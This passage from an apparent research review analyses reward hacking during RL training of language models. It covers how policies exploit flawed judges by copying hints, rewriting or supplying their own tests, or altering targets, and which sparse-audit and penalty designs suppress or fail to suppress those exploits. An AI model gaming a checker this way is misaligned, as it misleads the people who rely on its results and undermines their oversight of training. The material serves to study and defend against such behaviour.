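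q(t) ≤ q(0) e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

Here D is an upper bound on the judge's pressure toward exploits relative to correct outputs, and κ is a constant such that ‖v_H‖²/p ≥ κq throughout. With D = 1 and λκ = 2.5, the bound settles at 10%. Doubling λκ would halve that limit.

Part of the judge's pressure grows with q, because a larger share of the reward then goes to exploits. Another part can strengthen or oppose this effect, depending on whether the parameter changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct outputs. In a simple case given by Moya and colleagues, where each kind of output has its own logit, the judge's reward raises the share of exploits if they are already more common than correct outputs and lowers it if they are less common. Audits that start late may therefore need a stronger correction.

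The theorem assumes that every exploit is audited, so it doesn't address transfer. The version for partial audits replaces ‖v_H‖² with v_H · v_A. The same bound on q holds if v_H · v_A / p stays at or above κq throughout the period. Like the basic alignment condition, this condition concerns the total, so some unaudited exploits can still become more common.

In the softmax example, the projection even makes transfer harder. Without the judge's reward, a plain penalty on symbols makes opening phrases less likely if s is above 0.33, but the projected penalty does so only if s is above about 0.46. This is because the projection adds back some of the push toward accepted outputs, including opening phrases, to keep acceptance growing.

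Moya and colleagues tested partial coverage in two artificial decision problems, one with fixed features and one with a small neural network. They varied the fraction of exploits audited from none to all, and kept the same audited set throughout training. Greater coverage lowered the final probability of exploits, almost to zero in the neural version. Some exploits could never be audited, so this resembles the direct experiment on transfer, but they reported only the total exploit probability, which combines audited and unaudited exploits. They also drew the features of all exploits around the same average, so audited exploits closely resembled unaudited ones by design. The results show that alignment between exploits can make up for missing audits, but they don't establish how similar real variants are.

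### How alignment weakens and reverses

A correction that works at the start of training may stop working later. One reason is that ∇p_A equals p_A∇log p_A, so the correction usually shrinks as the audited exploits become rare. In the example, the factor p_A falls from 0.30 to 0.02 as symbols become rarer. The judge's reward for opening phrases doesn't shrink with it.

The direction of the effect can also change. For example, a policy might write symbols with probability 0.02, opening phrases with probability 0.40, correct solutions with probability 0.30 and failures with probability 0.28. A step against symbols then lowers the probability of opening phrases only if s is above 0.52, compared with 0.33 for the original policy. With a shared feature of strength 0.4, the step would make opening phrases less likely under the original policy but makes them more likely here. If s is below about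 0.28, opening phrases gain more probability than symbols lose, so penalizing one exploit makes exploits more common overall.

This example keeps s fixed, but training a neural network also changes its features, so two exploits that share many parameters early on may share fewer later. For this reason, Moya and colleagues warn that accurate audits are not enough, and that the correction must stay strong enough in the right direction as the policy changes. A developer must also estimate g from samples, and an error in that estimate can make the projected correction slow the growth of acceptance after all.

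### Where probability goes when training pushes an output down

The softmax example is a small case of a general result by Ren and Sutherland on learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it for language models. For one small training step on prompt x, the change in the log-probabilities for another prompt x′ is approximately

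−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the logits, so it gives the direction of the push. The matrix K measures how far a parameter change made for x also moves the logits for x′. A accounts for the softmax, which forces the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example above, the shared feature enters through K, and the competition for freed probability comes from A. Because K links different prompts, penalizing a symbol for one problem can also change the probabilities of symbols and phrases written for another. The formula applies directly to one token at a time, and a whole output is a long chain of such predictions.

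*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simple form of the competition, in which lowering one output's probability raises the logit of every other output k in proportion to its probability p_k. In the original policy with s = 0, the correct solution's logit rises seven times as much as the opening phrase's. After the softmax, a step of size η that lowers log p₁ changes the log-probability of any other output k by η(p_k + p₁ − Σp_j²). This change can be negative, so an output can become less likely even though its logit rises. For three policies without a shared feature, each cell in the table shows an output's probability, followed by this change per unit of η.

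| Output | Original policy | Correct solutions dominate | Opening phrases dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare symbol, penalized | 0.30, −0.705 | 0.02, −1.450 | 0.02, −1.450 |
| Opening phrase | 0.05, +0.045 | 0.05, −0.420 | 0.63, +0.160 |
| Correct solution | 0.35, +0.345 | 0.63, +0.160 | 0.05, −0.420 |
| Honest failure | 0.30, +0.295 | 0.30, −0.170 | 0.30, −0.170 |

Lowering the probability of tokens that are already rare also lowers the probability of every other token except the most likely one. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and Ren's later *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that negative gradients of this kind also occur in GRPO. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole outputs.

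Squeezing can look like transfer. When correct solutions have most of the probability, penalizing symbols makes opening phrases rarer even if the two share no feature. Honest failures also become rarer, so the drop in opening phrases is not evidence that the model learned to avoid exploiting the judge's flaw. Tracking a rare output unrelated to the exploit can help distinguish squeezing from transfer. If an unaudited exploit has most of the probability instead, squeezing makes that exploit more common and all other outputs rarer.

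Much of this research concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of responses and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) proposes softening the downward push on rejected responses to limit squeezing. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) softens the push only for rejected responses that are already very unlikely, because pushing down the others still teaches the model something useful. The paper also reproduces squeezing in logistic regression, a much simpler model, so the problem is not limited to language models or DPO.

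Audits should cause less squeezing than DPO in one respect, because they penalize only outputs the policy has just written, while DPO's fixed dataset can keep pushing down a response the model would no longer write. With the same penalty and audit rate, a symbol with a probability of 0.02 receives a fifteenth as many penalties as one with a probability of 0.30. However, when an expert catches a rare symbol, the penalty can produce a single large update, especially if it is inversely weighted.

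*ANCORA* (2026) gives a reason to expect little transfer from a small sample. With eight outputs of which one is correct, GRPO puts a weight of 1/8 on each of the seven wrong ones. The paper compares this with an ideal gradient over all possible outputs, which would give each wrong output a weight of 1/1,000 if there were 1,000 outputs. It argues that over many steps the policy learns to avoid the particular wrong outputs it has sampled, instead of moving away from wrong outputs in general. But the effect on other outputs depends on K as well as on these gradient weights. In the softmax example, penalizing a single symbol is enough to lower the probability of opening phrases if the shared feature is strong.

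### Similar outputs sink together

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied a side effect of DPO called likelihood displacement. Training widens the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, but both become less likely, so some other response must become more likely.

The experiments used small and medium-sized models, trained on a single prompt that asks for a one-word reaction to a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

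The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, called its unembedding, and its score is the dot product of that vector with a vector summarizing the text so far. Training on a pair of tokens moves the summary vector along the difference between their unembeddings. If the tokens are similar, most of what their unembeddings share cancels out, and the remaining difference can point toward a word with the opposite meaning.

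For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score calculated from the model's internal vectors, called hidden embeddings. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²

A higher score means the model represents the responses more similarly. The score identified the training pairs that caused most of the displacement, while other measures based on hidden embeddings or shared tokens did not. Because of displacement, training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead reduced its refusal rate on a test set from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing high-scoring pairs from the training data prevented this more effectively than adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses.

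The same tendency means that when an expert penalizes a symbol in an audit, outputs that the policy represents similarly also tend to become less likely. This helps when those outputs are unaudited exploits, which is transfer, but harms when they are correct answers, which is over-spreading. The result also suggests that the policy could drift toward a new exploit. Training that rewards worked solutions and penalizes symbols moves the policy along the difference between them, which could favour a page of confident but wrong algebra because it resembles a solution much more than a symbol. The judge may accept that page. Razin and colleagues tested preference pairs and did not study exploits of a judge, so this remains a prediction.

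Later work found likelihood displacement in GRPO, the method used in most of the audit studies. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes cases in which training barely raises the probability of a correct answer, or lowers it, and calls this lazy likelihood displacement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) proves that the problem grows when the wrong responses are already unlikely and when their embeddings resemble those of correct ones. These are the conditions for squeezing and for likelihood displacement, so penalizing a rare exploit that looks like honest work risks both.

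### When the penalty also lowers correct outputs

By the same reasoning as before, a plain penalty lowers the probability of correct outputs if ∇p_G · ∇p_A is positive, unless the judge's reward outweighs it. Moya and colleagues built an example in which every output has four features. In the first two, correct outputs average (4, −1), exploits (4, 1) and rejected outputs (0, −0.5), and the other two average zero. If the three groups are equally likely and the expert audits every exploit, the dot product is

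(1/9)(16/9 − 35/36) = 29/324

The first feature, which exploits and correct outputs share, contributes the positive part of the dot product, and the second, which separates them, contributes the negative part. Since the shared feature contributes more, the penalty makes both groups less likely. If the first feature averaged 1 instead of 4 in the accepted groups, the dot product would be −31/324, and the same penalty would make correct outputs more likely.

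A penalty can lower the probability of a rare type of correct answer without lowering the total probability of correct outputs. Suppose the correct solutions in the softmax example consist of full solutions, with probability 0.30, and one-number answers, with probability 0.05. Suppose also that symbols, opening phrases and one-number answers share a feature for shortness instead of the earlier feature. A step that penalizes symbols then changes the log-probabilities of opening phrases and one-number answers by the same amount, −η(0.36s² − 0.075). If s is above about 0.46, both become less likely. The judge accepts both, so neither its reward nor the projection can separate them. To separate them, a policy would need another feature, such as whether the output contains a number, and audits that train the policy to use it.

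The projection has another weakness if the judge rejects some correct outputs. It preserves the growth of accepted outputs, but the policy may also write fewer of the correct outputs that the judge rejects. Total correctness can then fall even as exploits become rarer and accepted correct answers become more common.

A measurement by Li and colleagues suggests that over-spreading is a realistic risk. They estimated the gradients of the probabilities of exploits and of correct outputs for a 4-billion-parameter model partway through training on programming problems, and found a cosine of 0.50 between them. A small step in the direction that lowers exploits fastest would therefore lower correct outputs half as fast as a step of the same length in the direction that lowers correct outputs fastest. One likely reason is that correct programs in this environment often contain the exploit too. The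 judge runs a test function if the program supplies one, and policies trained without audits often wrote their own even in programs that also passed the real tests. The estimate comes from one checkpoint, and the cosine could differ in tasks where exploits and honest answers look less alike.

### Scoring a caught exploit in a GRPO group

So far, a penalty has meant a direct push against an exploit. In GRPO, the developer changes a reward, and the push depends on how that reward compares with the others in the group. Li and colleagues call the penalty that exactly reverses the advantages in an all-exploit group the reflected penalty. It gives a caught exploit a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for an accepted output and b is the reward for a well-formed failure.

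Suppose a group of 16 outputs contains four exploits and twelve failures, and an expert catches all four exploits. We use a = 3.5 and b = 0.5, the rewards from their programming experiments. The table shows an exploit's advantage for different rewards, with and without division by the group's standard deviation.

| Reward for a caught exploit | Advantage, undivided | Advantage, divided |
|---|---|---|
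| 3.5 (no penalty) | +2.25 | +1.68 |
| 2.0 (half the gain removed) | +1.13 | +1.68 |
| 0.5 (ordinary failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | −0.56 | −1.68 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −2.25 | −1.68 |

The reflected penalty works with either formula. With division by the standard deviation, any reward below that of a failure has almost the same effect. But division also cancels the effect of a partial discount. Removing half the gain doesn't change the exploits' advantage, because the differences between rewards and the standard deviation shrink by the same proportion. A developer who reduces the reward for a suspected exploit but keeps it above that of a failure may therefore achieve nothing in such a group.

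When a group also contains correct answers, exactly reversing the exploits' advantage requires a different reward. If the other outputs' rewards average μ, the exploits should get 2μ − a. In the group of eight from the first example, the six outputs other than the symbol and the opening phrase average 1/6, so each caught exploit should get −2/3. Its advantage then changes from +1.21 to −1.21, whereas a reward of −1 would give −1.37. To calculate μ correctly, the expert must check every accepted output in the group.

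Sparse audits leave some exploits uncaught, and the developer may try to compensate with a very large penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the penalty's effect, which Li and colleagues call saturation. In a group of K outputs, no advantage can exceed (K − 1)/√K in magnitude, which gives the limit of −2.47 for a group of eight.

Li and colleagues give an example with eight outputs, four exploits and four failures. The rewards and the 28% audit rate are those of their arithmetic task, so a caught exploit gets about −5.94. They measure the push on exploits by adding up the exploits' advantages and dividing by the group size. The table shows this quantity, the exploit mass, for each possible number of caught exploits.

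| Exploits caught | Probability | Advantage if caught | Advantage if missed | Exploit mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | none caught | +0.94 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 42% | −2.42 | +0.59 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 24% | −1.60 | +0.75 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.20 | +0.96 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1% | −0.94 | none missed | −0.47 |

The expected exploit mass is +0.016, compared with +0.468 without audits and −0.468 if the expert audits every exploit and gives each the reflected reward of −0.8. Inverse weighting depends on rare but very large pushes, and saturation caps them. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected mass would be −0.25 under both sparse and full audits. The group-level correction from the previous section also avoids the problem.

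A large penalty can still help in some groups, because it also shrinks the positive advantages of the exploits that the audit misses. Li and colleagues give an example of a group of 16 with eight exploits, two correct answers and six failures, in which the expert checks 40% of accepted outputs on average. If caught exploits get a reward of −11.5, the expected mass is −0.149 when single outputs are audited at random and +0.033 when the whole group is audited with 40% probability. If they get 0, whole-group audits do slightly better, with an expected mass of +0.116 compared with +0.132 for single-output audits. Of these four combinations, only the heavy penalty with single-output audits pushes exploits down on average in this group.

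The exploit mass counts the pushes on exploits but doesn't measure how far each push moves the policy. To examine this, Li and colleagues randomly swapped advantages among the exploits in each partly audited group, which leaves the mass unchanged, and measured how far the update moved in the direction that raises the total exploit probability. In one set of eight batches, the typical change from swapping was 2.2 times as large as the average net movement. In another set with a different sampling method, it was 0.85 times as large. If exploits of the same problem were interchangeable to the policy, swapping would have made no difference. A penalty can therefore have quite different effects depending on which of a prompt's exploits the expert catches.

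## Training experiments in which only some outputs are audited

Two research groups have trained language models with partial audits and counted the exploits that remained. Moya and colleagues taught a small model an exploit and then almost removed it by auditing a quarter of the outputs that the judge accepted. Li and colleagues used larger models on arithmetic and programming problems. With the same penalty and budget rule, the final share of outputs that were exploits ranged from almost zero to more than half, depending on which outputs they audited. In both studies, a program replaced the expert and checked outputs against the right answers or ran the real tests. The researchers could therefore label every output to measure the results, but they used only the labels from audits in training.

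### A planted exploit in a digit task

Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table in the prompt. If the table turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. An output is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the judge checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint, such as 211211211221, that ends in the right pair but has mistakes before it, so the model can exploit the judge by copying the hint.

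The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the judge would reject. On the test set, 30.5% of the resulting policy's outputs were correct and 39.1% were exploits. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 outputs each, and repeated the run with five random seeds.

Without audits, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell to 2.2%. In the audited runs, every accepted output had the same chance of being audited, and the researchers used the audit results to estimate which parameter changes would make exploits rarer. They applied this correction both with and without the projection that protects acceptance. The table shows the average results on test prompts.

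| Accepted outputs audited | Correct, with projection | Exploits, with projection | Correct, without projection | Exploits, without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

The runs with 25% auditing needed 72 audits on average, compared with 293 for full auditing. Each test used 128 outputs, so the 1.3-point gap in correctness between 50% and 25% auditing with projection amounts to fewer than two outputs per run. Projection didn't improve the final results, but it sped up learning. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

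Two features of the experiment helped sparse audits succeed. The policy could already solve the task almost a third of the time, so it had a good alternative to copying. The researchers also rescaled each correction to be at least as large as the optimizer's own step, so the correction was as large when a round's audits caught one exploit as when they caught ten. A fixed penalty on the reward has a weaker effect when audits catch fewer exploits.

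A policy can exploit the judge's flaw in at least two ways. It can copy the hint, or it can attempt the replacements and get the last pair right despite an earlier mistake. A judge that compared all twelve digits would reject both. The researchers taught the policy only to copy the hint, exempted neither kind of exploit from audits, and reported only the total exploit rate. The experiment therefore shows that random audits can reduce unaudited instances of an exploit, but not whether penalties on copied hints would also reduce mistaken attempts.

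### Two environments with known exploits

Li and colleagues used two environments that other researchers had built to study reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns an arithmetic game into a small programming task. One file contains some numbers, a target and a blank for an expression that must reach the target using each number once. Another file contains the test. The policy writes both files, and the judge accepts the output if the test passes.

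The policy can therefore change the target to a value it can reach, change the numbers, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Changing the target and changing the numbers are variants of the same exploit, because both would stop working if the judge read the problem from its own copy. Rewriting the test exploits a different flaw, which protecting the test file would fix.

Which exploit becomes most common depends on the policy's earlier training. When Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning alone, it changed the target in all of its exploits and also changed the numbers in about 7% of them. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which they fine-tuned before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were exploits. After reinforcement learning, this model rewrote the test in almost all of its exploits.

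The other environment comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The policy, Qwen3-4B, writes programs to solve coding exercises from the website LeetCode. The judge normally runs the problem's tests, but if an output defines a function called run_tests, the judge runs that instead. The policy can therefore pass by supplying a test that checks nothing. Some programs define their own tests and also pass the real ones. Li and colleagues count these as correct, so an audit never penalizes them.

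In each environment, Li and colleagues first trained without audits until about a quarter of outputs were exploits. They then compared audit designs over 40 more steps of 256 outputs each. The Countdown-Code policy was the 3-billion-parameter model, whose main exploit was changing the target. The audit budget was 33% of accepted outputs in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. A caught exploit usually received the reflected penalty, which was −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code.

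### Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted outputs

The best design in these experiments, low-pass auditing, sorts the groups in a batch by how many outputs the judge accepted. Starting with the group that has the fewest, the expert checks every accepted output in each group until the budget runs out. Suppose five groups contain 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 accepted outputs, and the expert can check 10 of these 30. The three smallest groups use 7 checks. The remaining 3 cannot cover the group of 8, so the expert audits that whole group with probability 3/8, which brings the expected total to 10.

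Low-pass auditing starts with the groups that have the fewest accepted outputs. GRPO reinforces an exploit most when the judge accepts few other outputs to the same prompt, so auditing one of these groups can remove much more of that reinforcement. Li and colleagues prove that low-pass auditing minimizes the exploit mass among designs that audit whole groups, select them by the number of accepted outputs and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit's value doesn't rise with that number.

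Small groups also tend to come from hard problems, where an accepted output is more likely to be an exploit. In the first five training steps on LeetCode, 55–63% of low-pass audits caught an exploit, compared with 44–46% of audits in randomly chosen groups.

The table shows the results for the last ten steps in LeetCode. Each range covers three seeds, except for the run without audits, which had only one.

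| Audits | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits | Outputs that define their own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 98.3% |
| Random single outputs, 33% of those accepted | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | 90.9–93.0% |
| Random groups, 33% | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 83.7–94.5% |
| Low-pass groups, 33% | −2.5 | 0.0–0.2% | 0.12–0.39% |
| All accepted outputs | 0.5, as for a failure | 1.4–21.1% | 1.8–43.0% |
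| All accepted outputs | −2.5 | 0.0% | 0.0–0.1% |

Low-pass auditing removed most exploits within about ten steps. It used 53% as many audits as random group auditing, because the audit budget is a share of accepted outputs and fewer exploits meant fewer accepted outputs. On held-out problems, exploits made up 0.1–0.3% of outputs after low-pass auditing and 49–62% after random group auditing, compared with 14.9% for the starting policy. Held-out accuracy did not differ detectably between the two designs.

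A single pair of runs in Countdown-Code gave a similar result. The exploit rate ended at 0.08% with low-pass auditing and 50.1% with random groups, and the low-pass policy's solve rate on held-out problems was 5.3 percentage points higher.

The failure of random audits is less surprising given an exploit's average reward. An exploit in LeetCode earns 3.5 if it escapes and −2.5 if the expert catches it. If the expert catches a third, the average is 1.5, while an honest failure earns only 0.5. Low-pass audits caught more exploits, roughly 42% judging by the early catch rates, but the average was still about 1. Their success must therefore depend largely on which outputs are audited. They reverse the strongest pushes toward exploits and leave the weaker ones in place.

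Random audits can work with a heavier penalty. Li and colleagues randomly audited 40% of accepted outputs and gave the exploits they caught a reward of −11.5, which lowers an exploit's average reward to −2.5. Auditing single outputs kept exploits below 2% late in training in one seed but left them at 13.7% in the other. Auditing whole groups failed in both seeds. These results fit the earlier calculation for a group of 16 with the same penalty and audit rate, in which only single-output audits pushed exploits down on average.

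Good targeting cannot make up for a penalty that is too light. In another comparison, the expert audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted outputs at every step, and a caught exploit earned the same reward as a failure. Exploits ended at 46.4%, no better than the 42.5% from auditing eight random groups. When a caught exploit earned −2.5 instead, the same targeting brought exploits down to 0.04%. The lighter penalty only cancelled the push toward exploits in groups without correct answers, and exploits continued to spread in other groups. In the runs with the lighter penalty, the share of exploits that were in groups with at least 12 accepted outputs rose from about half to over 80%. The eight groups with the fewest accepted outputs then contained no more exploits than random groups did, so targeting them no longer had an advantage.

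### Too few audits and temporary success

In LeetCode, low-pass auditing worked with a budget of 20% of accepted outputs but not with 10%. Li and colleagues ran two seeds at each level. Exploits ended at 0.12% and 0.27% with the 20% budget, and at 40.2% and 45.0% with the 10% budget.

An audit budget of 10% still supplied enough information to suppress the exploit. When the researchers multiplied the resulting changes in advantages by 3.1, exploits fell to 0.04% with only 456 audits in a run of 10,240 outputs. The group-level correction from the section on statistical theory, which also enlarges the effect of each audit, reduced exploits to 0.82% at the same budget. Each result comes from one run, but together they suggest that the unscaled penalties had failed because they were too weak.

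A heavier penalty was a less reliable substitute. With a 10% audit budget and a reward of −11.5 for caught exploits, the exploit rate fell to 2.0% around steps 16–20, then climbed to 10.2% in the last five steps. When the researchers continued the run with a fresh optimizer, the rate reached 44.9% within ten more steps.

They didn't establish why the exploit returned. It may have returned because the correction weakens as audited exploits become rare, while each unaudited one still earns full reward, as described in the section on learning theory. The other successful runs also lasted only 40 steps, and Li and colleagues did not test whether exploits would return later. We should therefore be careful about calling any of these exploits eliminated.

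Starting the audits later also seems to make suppression harder. In the runs described so far, audits started after 80 steps of unaudited training in LeetCode, and low-pass auditing with a 20% budget was enough. In a pilot where they started after 120 steps, the same method and budget left exploits at 31.3%. This was a single run, but it fits the analysis by Moya and colleagues, in which exploits receive more of the judge's reinforcement when they already make up a larger share of accepted outputs.

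### The cost of noisy corrections

Low-pass auditing does not guarantee that every output gets the right reward on average. Li and colleagues compared it with two corrections designed to match a full audit on average: inverse weighting of single-output audits and the group-level correction.

Inversely weighted audits and the group-level correction both suppressed exploits in Countdown-Code. The inversely weighted audits left fewer than 1% in all three seeds when training did not divide by the standard deviation. The group-level correction left between 0.35% and 2.19%. But at the same budget, held-out accuracy was 6.1–11.8 percentage points lower with inverse weighting than with low-pass auditing, and 8.0–11.5 points lower with the group-level correction.

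The accuracy loss came from randomness in the corrections' estimates of the full-audit update and from how the audits were spread across groups. The full-audit update itself was not the cause, because when the researchers trained with a full audit in three seeds, held-out accuracy stayed within about two points of low-pass auditing. When they put more of the group-level correction's audits in groups with few accepted outputs, it recovered 6.8 points in one seed.

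Some of the less accurate policies wrote answers that reached the length limit. Li and colleagues let the unfinished answers continue to twice the limit, but only 9 of 1,779 from the inversely weighted runs and 7 of 1,863 from one group-level run were correct. Cut-off answers alone therefore don't explain the gap in accuracy.

Dividing by the standard deviation caused a different problem in training, the saturation effect. With inversely weighted audits, exploits remained at 19.1% in a single run with the division, compared with 0.8% without it for the same seed.

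The projected correction worked in the digit task but did badly in Countdown-Code. In its original form, it ruined the policy within one step. Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimizer, but exploits still rose to 64.8%, compared with 15.2% without the projection. They point out that this method keeps the judge's reward for every exploit, so each training step still reinforces exploits. The digit task used a much smaller model, had an easy honest solution and set the size of the correction by a different rule, so its results are weak evidence about harder tasks.

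Li and colleagues also tried discarding the groups that the expert had not audited, so that the judge's unchecked verdicts never affected training. In their only run of this method, the exploit rate was 0.04%. However, 34.4% of the policy's held-out outputs contained no answer, almost always because they had reached the length limit.

### Predicting the outcome from the starting policy

To predict whether an audit design would work before a training run, Li and colleagues took the starting policy's outputs on about 1,000 prompts and calculated the exploit mass that each design would leave. They predicted that exploits would make up less than 2% of outputs in the last ten training steps if the exploit mass was negative, and at least 10% if it was positive.

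The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which the researchers had committed to it before training. The other three of those 16 ended between the two thresholds, at 2.19%, 3.44% and 7.9%. The run that ended at 7.9% had the heavy penalty and the 10% budget, and the researchers had predicted failure for it.

The method also mispredicted three of the four runs that used random audits of 40% and a reward of −11.5. Both whole-group runs failed despite a slightly negative exploit mass of −0.002. The single-output design had a more negative exploit mass, −0.067, but worked in only one of two seeds. The researchers counted their prediction for the continued heavy-penalty run separately. They expected fewer than 10% exploits and measured 40.5%.

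These results support using the sign as a rough check, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than the count of 33 suggests, because many of the runs repeat the same design with another seed and all of them use the same two environments. Li and colleagues also did not compare the method with a simpler rule. Calculating the exploit mass requires knowing which accepted outputs are exploits. One set of 1,000 Countdown-Code groups contained 5,250 accepted outputs, while a whole low-pass training run used about 1,400 audits.

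The size of the exploit mass was less useful than its sign. Li and colleagues designed a rule that audits only part of each group and should leave a more negative exploit mass than low-pass auditing. In the pilot that started after 120 steps, the rule kept the exploit mass more negative throughout, yet exploits ended at 47.8%, compared with 31.3% for low-pass auditing. The exploit mass treats all exploits as interchangeable, but the swapping test in the previous section showed that an update's effect depends on which of a prompt's exploits is penalized. Whole-group audits avoid this source of noise by treating all the exploits in a group alike. The researchers could not establish whether this noise explains the rule's failure.

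### How far the penalties spread

In the successful LeetCode runs, penalties on audited exploits reduced unaudited copies of the same exploit, including copies written for new problems. Outputs that define their own tests and also pass the real ones almost disappeared too, even though an audit never lowers their reward and their advantage is the same as that of any other correct program in the group. In the last ten steps, they made up 37% of outputs in runs without audits and at most 0.12% in runs with low-pass auditing.

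The fall extended to problems where the policy had no need to cheat. On the easiest third of a set of held-out problems, the starting policy always gave correct programs, but 15.1% of its outputs defined their own tests. After low-pass auditing, 0.02% did, and 98.3% of outputs were correct. After random group audits, 98.6% of outputs defined their own tests, and 97.5% were correct.

Since the reward did not discourage these programs, the penalties probably spread to them through the policy's shared parameters. This is the clearest sign of such spreading in the published runs, and accuracy did not fall. But the penalized and unpenalized outputs contain the same kind of test function and differ only in whether the rest of the program works. A policy that often cannot distinguish its correct programs from its incorrect ones has little basis for treating the two cases differently. Bare symbols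 and opening phrases look much less alike, so penalties may spread less easily between them.

Rewarding one kind of output can also reinforce a related exploit. When the expert audited every accepted output but gave exploits only the same reward as failures, one seed ended with 21.1% of its outputs being exploits and another 16.3% being correct but defining their own tests. Li and colleagues note that rewarding such correct outputs reinforces the habit of writing one's own tests. In the same way, an unaudited variant that keeps its reward could help an audited exploit persist.

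In the runs with random audits, the expert caught about a third of the exploits, and the ones that escaped were the same kind of output as the ones caught. Exploits still rose from about a quarter of outputs to at least 36%. If a penalty cannot suppress unaudited copies of the same exploit, it is unlikely to suppress a less similar variant.

Li and colleagues did not measure transfer between variants, because they never exempted a variant from audits or counted different kinds of exploit separately. Their Countdown-Code results do provide some evidence about drift. The full check compares the expression with the original numbers and target, so it catches wrong answers that rely on a changed target, changed numbers, or a rewritten test. With low-pass auditing, the total exploit rate fell to 0.08%, which rules out a switch to any of these exploits during the 40 steps. However, the expert would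 have penalized such a switch too. In LeetCode, a program that passed the real tests by some other trick would have counted as correct.

Khalifa and colleagues provide the only evidence here about two clearly different exploits. They repeated the reinforcement learning in Countdown-Code, starting from the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, which still produced almost no exploits, but reduced the reward of every exploit by 25%, 50% or 75%. Without penalties, exploits had reached 96% of outputs in the final evaluation. All three penalties kept them below 20%, and larger penalties worked better.

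They then gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, where a policy can cheat by copying the answers from the visible tests into its program. A monitoring model checked the programs that passed those tests for this cheating. It flagged 3% of programs from the original model, 38% after training without penalties, and 15% after training with the largest penalty. On a set of LeetCode problems, the largest penalty lowered the rate from 14% to 3%.

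Penalizing one exploit thus reduced a different one in another setting. The two are not variants of the same exploit, because protecting the test file would not stop a policy from copying answers. The result therefore suggests that penalties can affect a broader tendency to cheat. But the researchers penalized every exploit, not a sparse sample, and did not train on HumanEval, so copying answers never earned a reward there. With sparse audits, the judge would keep rewarding an unaudited variant throughout training. The penalized models had also produced far fewer exploits during training, so they may have cheated less on HumanEval because they had formed less of a habit of cheating.

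## Experiments that close one loophole and watch which comes next

In the audited runs, an expert could penalize any kind of exploit, so those runs don't show what a policy does when one exploit stops earning reward but similar ones still do. Lyu and colleagues created that situation with a rule that rejected one family of content-free answers and left the judge's verdict on every other family unchanged. Their runs are closer in form to the direct experiment on transfer, but the rule rejects every answer in the family, while sparse audits catch only a few. Liu and colleagues closed loopholes one after another for up to 100 rounds, and several developers have described what happened after they repaired a training environment. Exploitation usually continued when a fix targeted one exploit at a time. Where it stopped, the evidence that the fix stopped it is weak.

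### Which exploit takes hold first

To tell whether closing one exploit changed what came next, we need to know what to expect without the change. Lyu and colleagues predict the first exploit to spread from its exposure, the number of rewarded copies that the starting policy should produce per training step:

exposure = outputs per step × propensity × false-positive rate

In one run, a lone opening brace spread before "Thought process:" did, although the judge accepted the brace on fewer problems (69% versus 86%). The starting policy wrote the brace in 2.46% of its outputs and "Thought process:" in only 0.66%. With 256 outputs per step, the exposure, or expected number of accepted outputs per step, was 4.33 for the brace and 1.46 for "Thought process:".

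An ordinary policy of this size almost never writes such answers. Of 174,760 answers sampled from the base model, only 19 belonged to any of the 14 families. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught the policy the exploits by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of these examples. The researchers rotated the doses across three starting policies, so that a family's propensity changed from one policy to the next while a given judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same. Exploits made up about a quarter of the examples, far more than a developer would expect to find in ordinary data.

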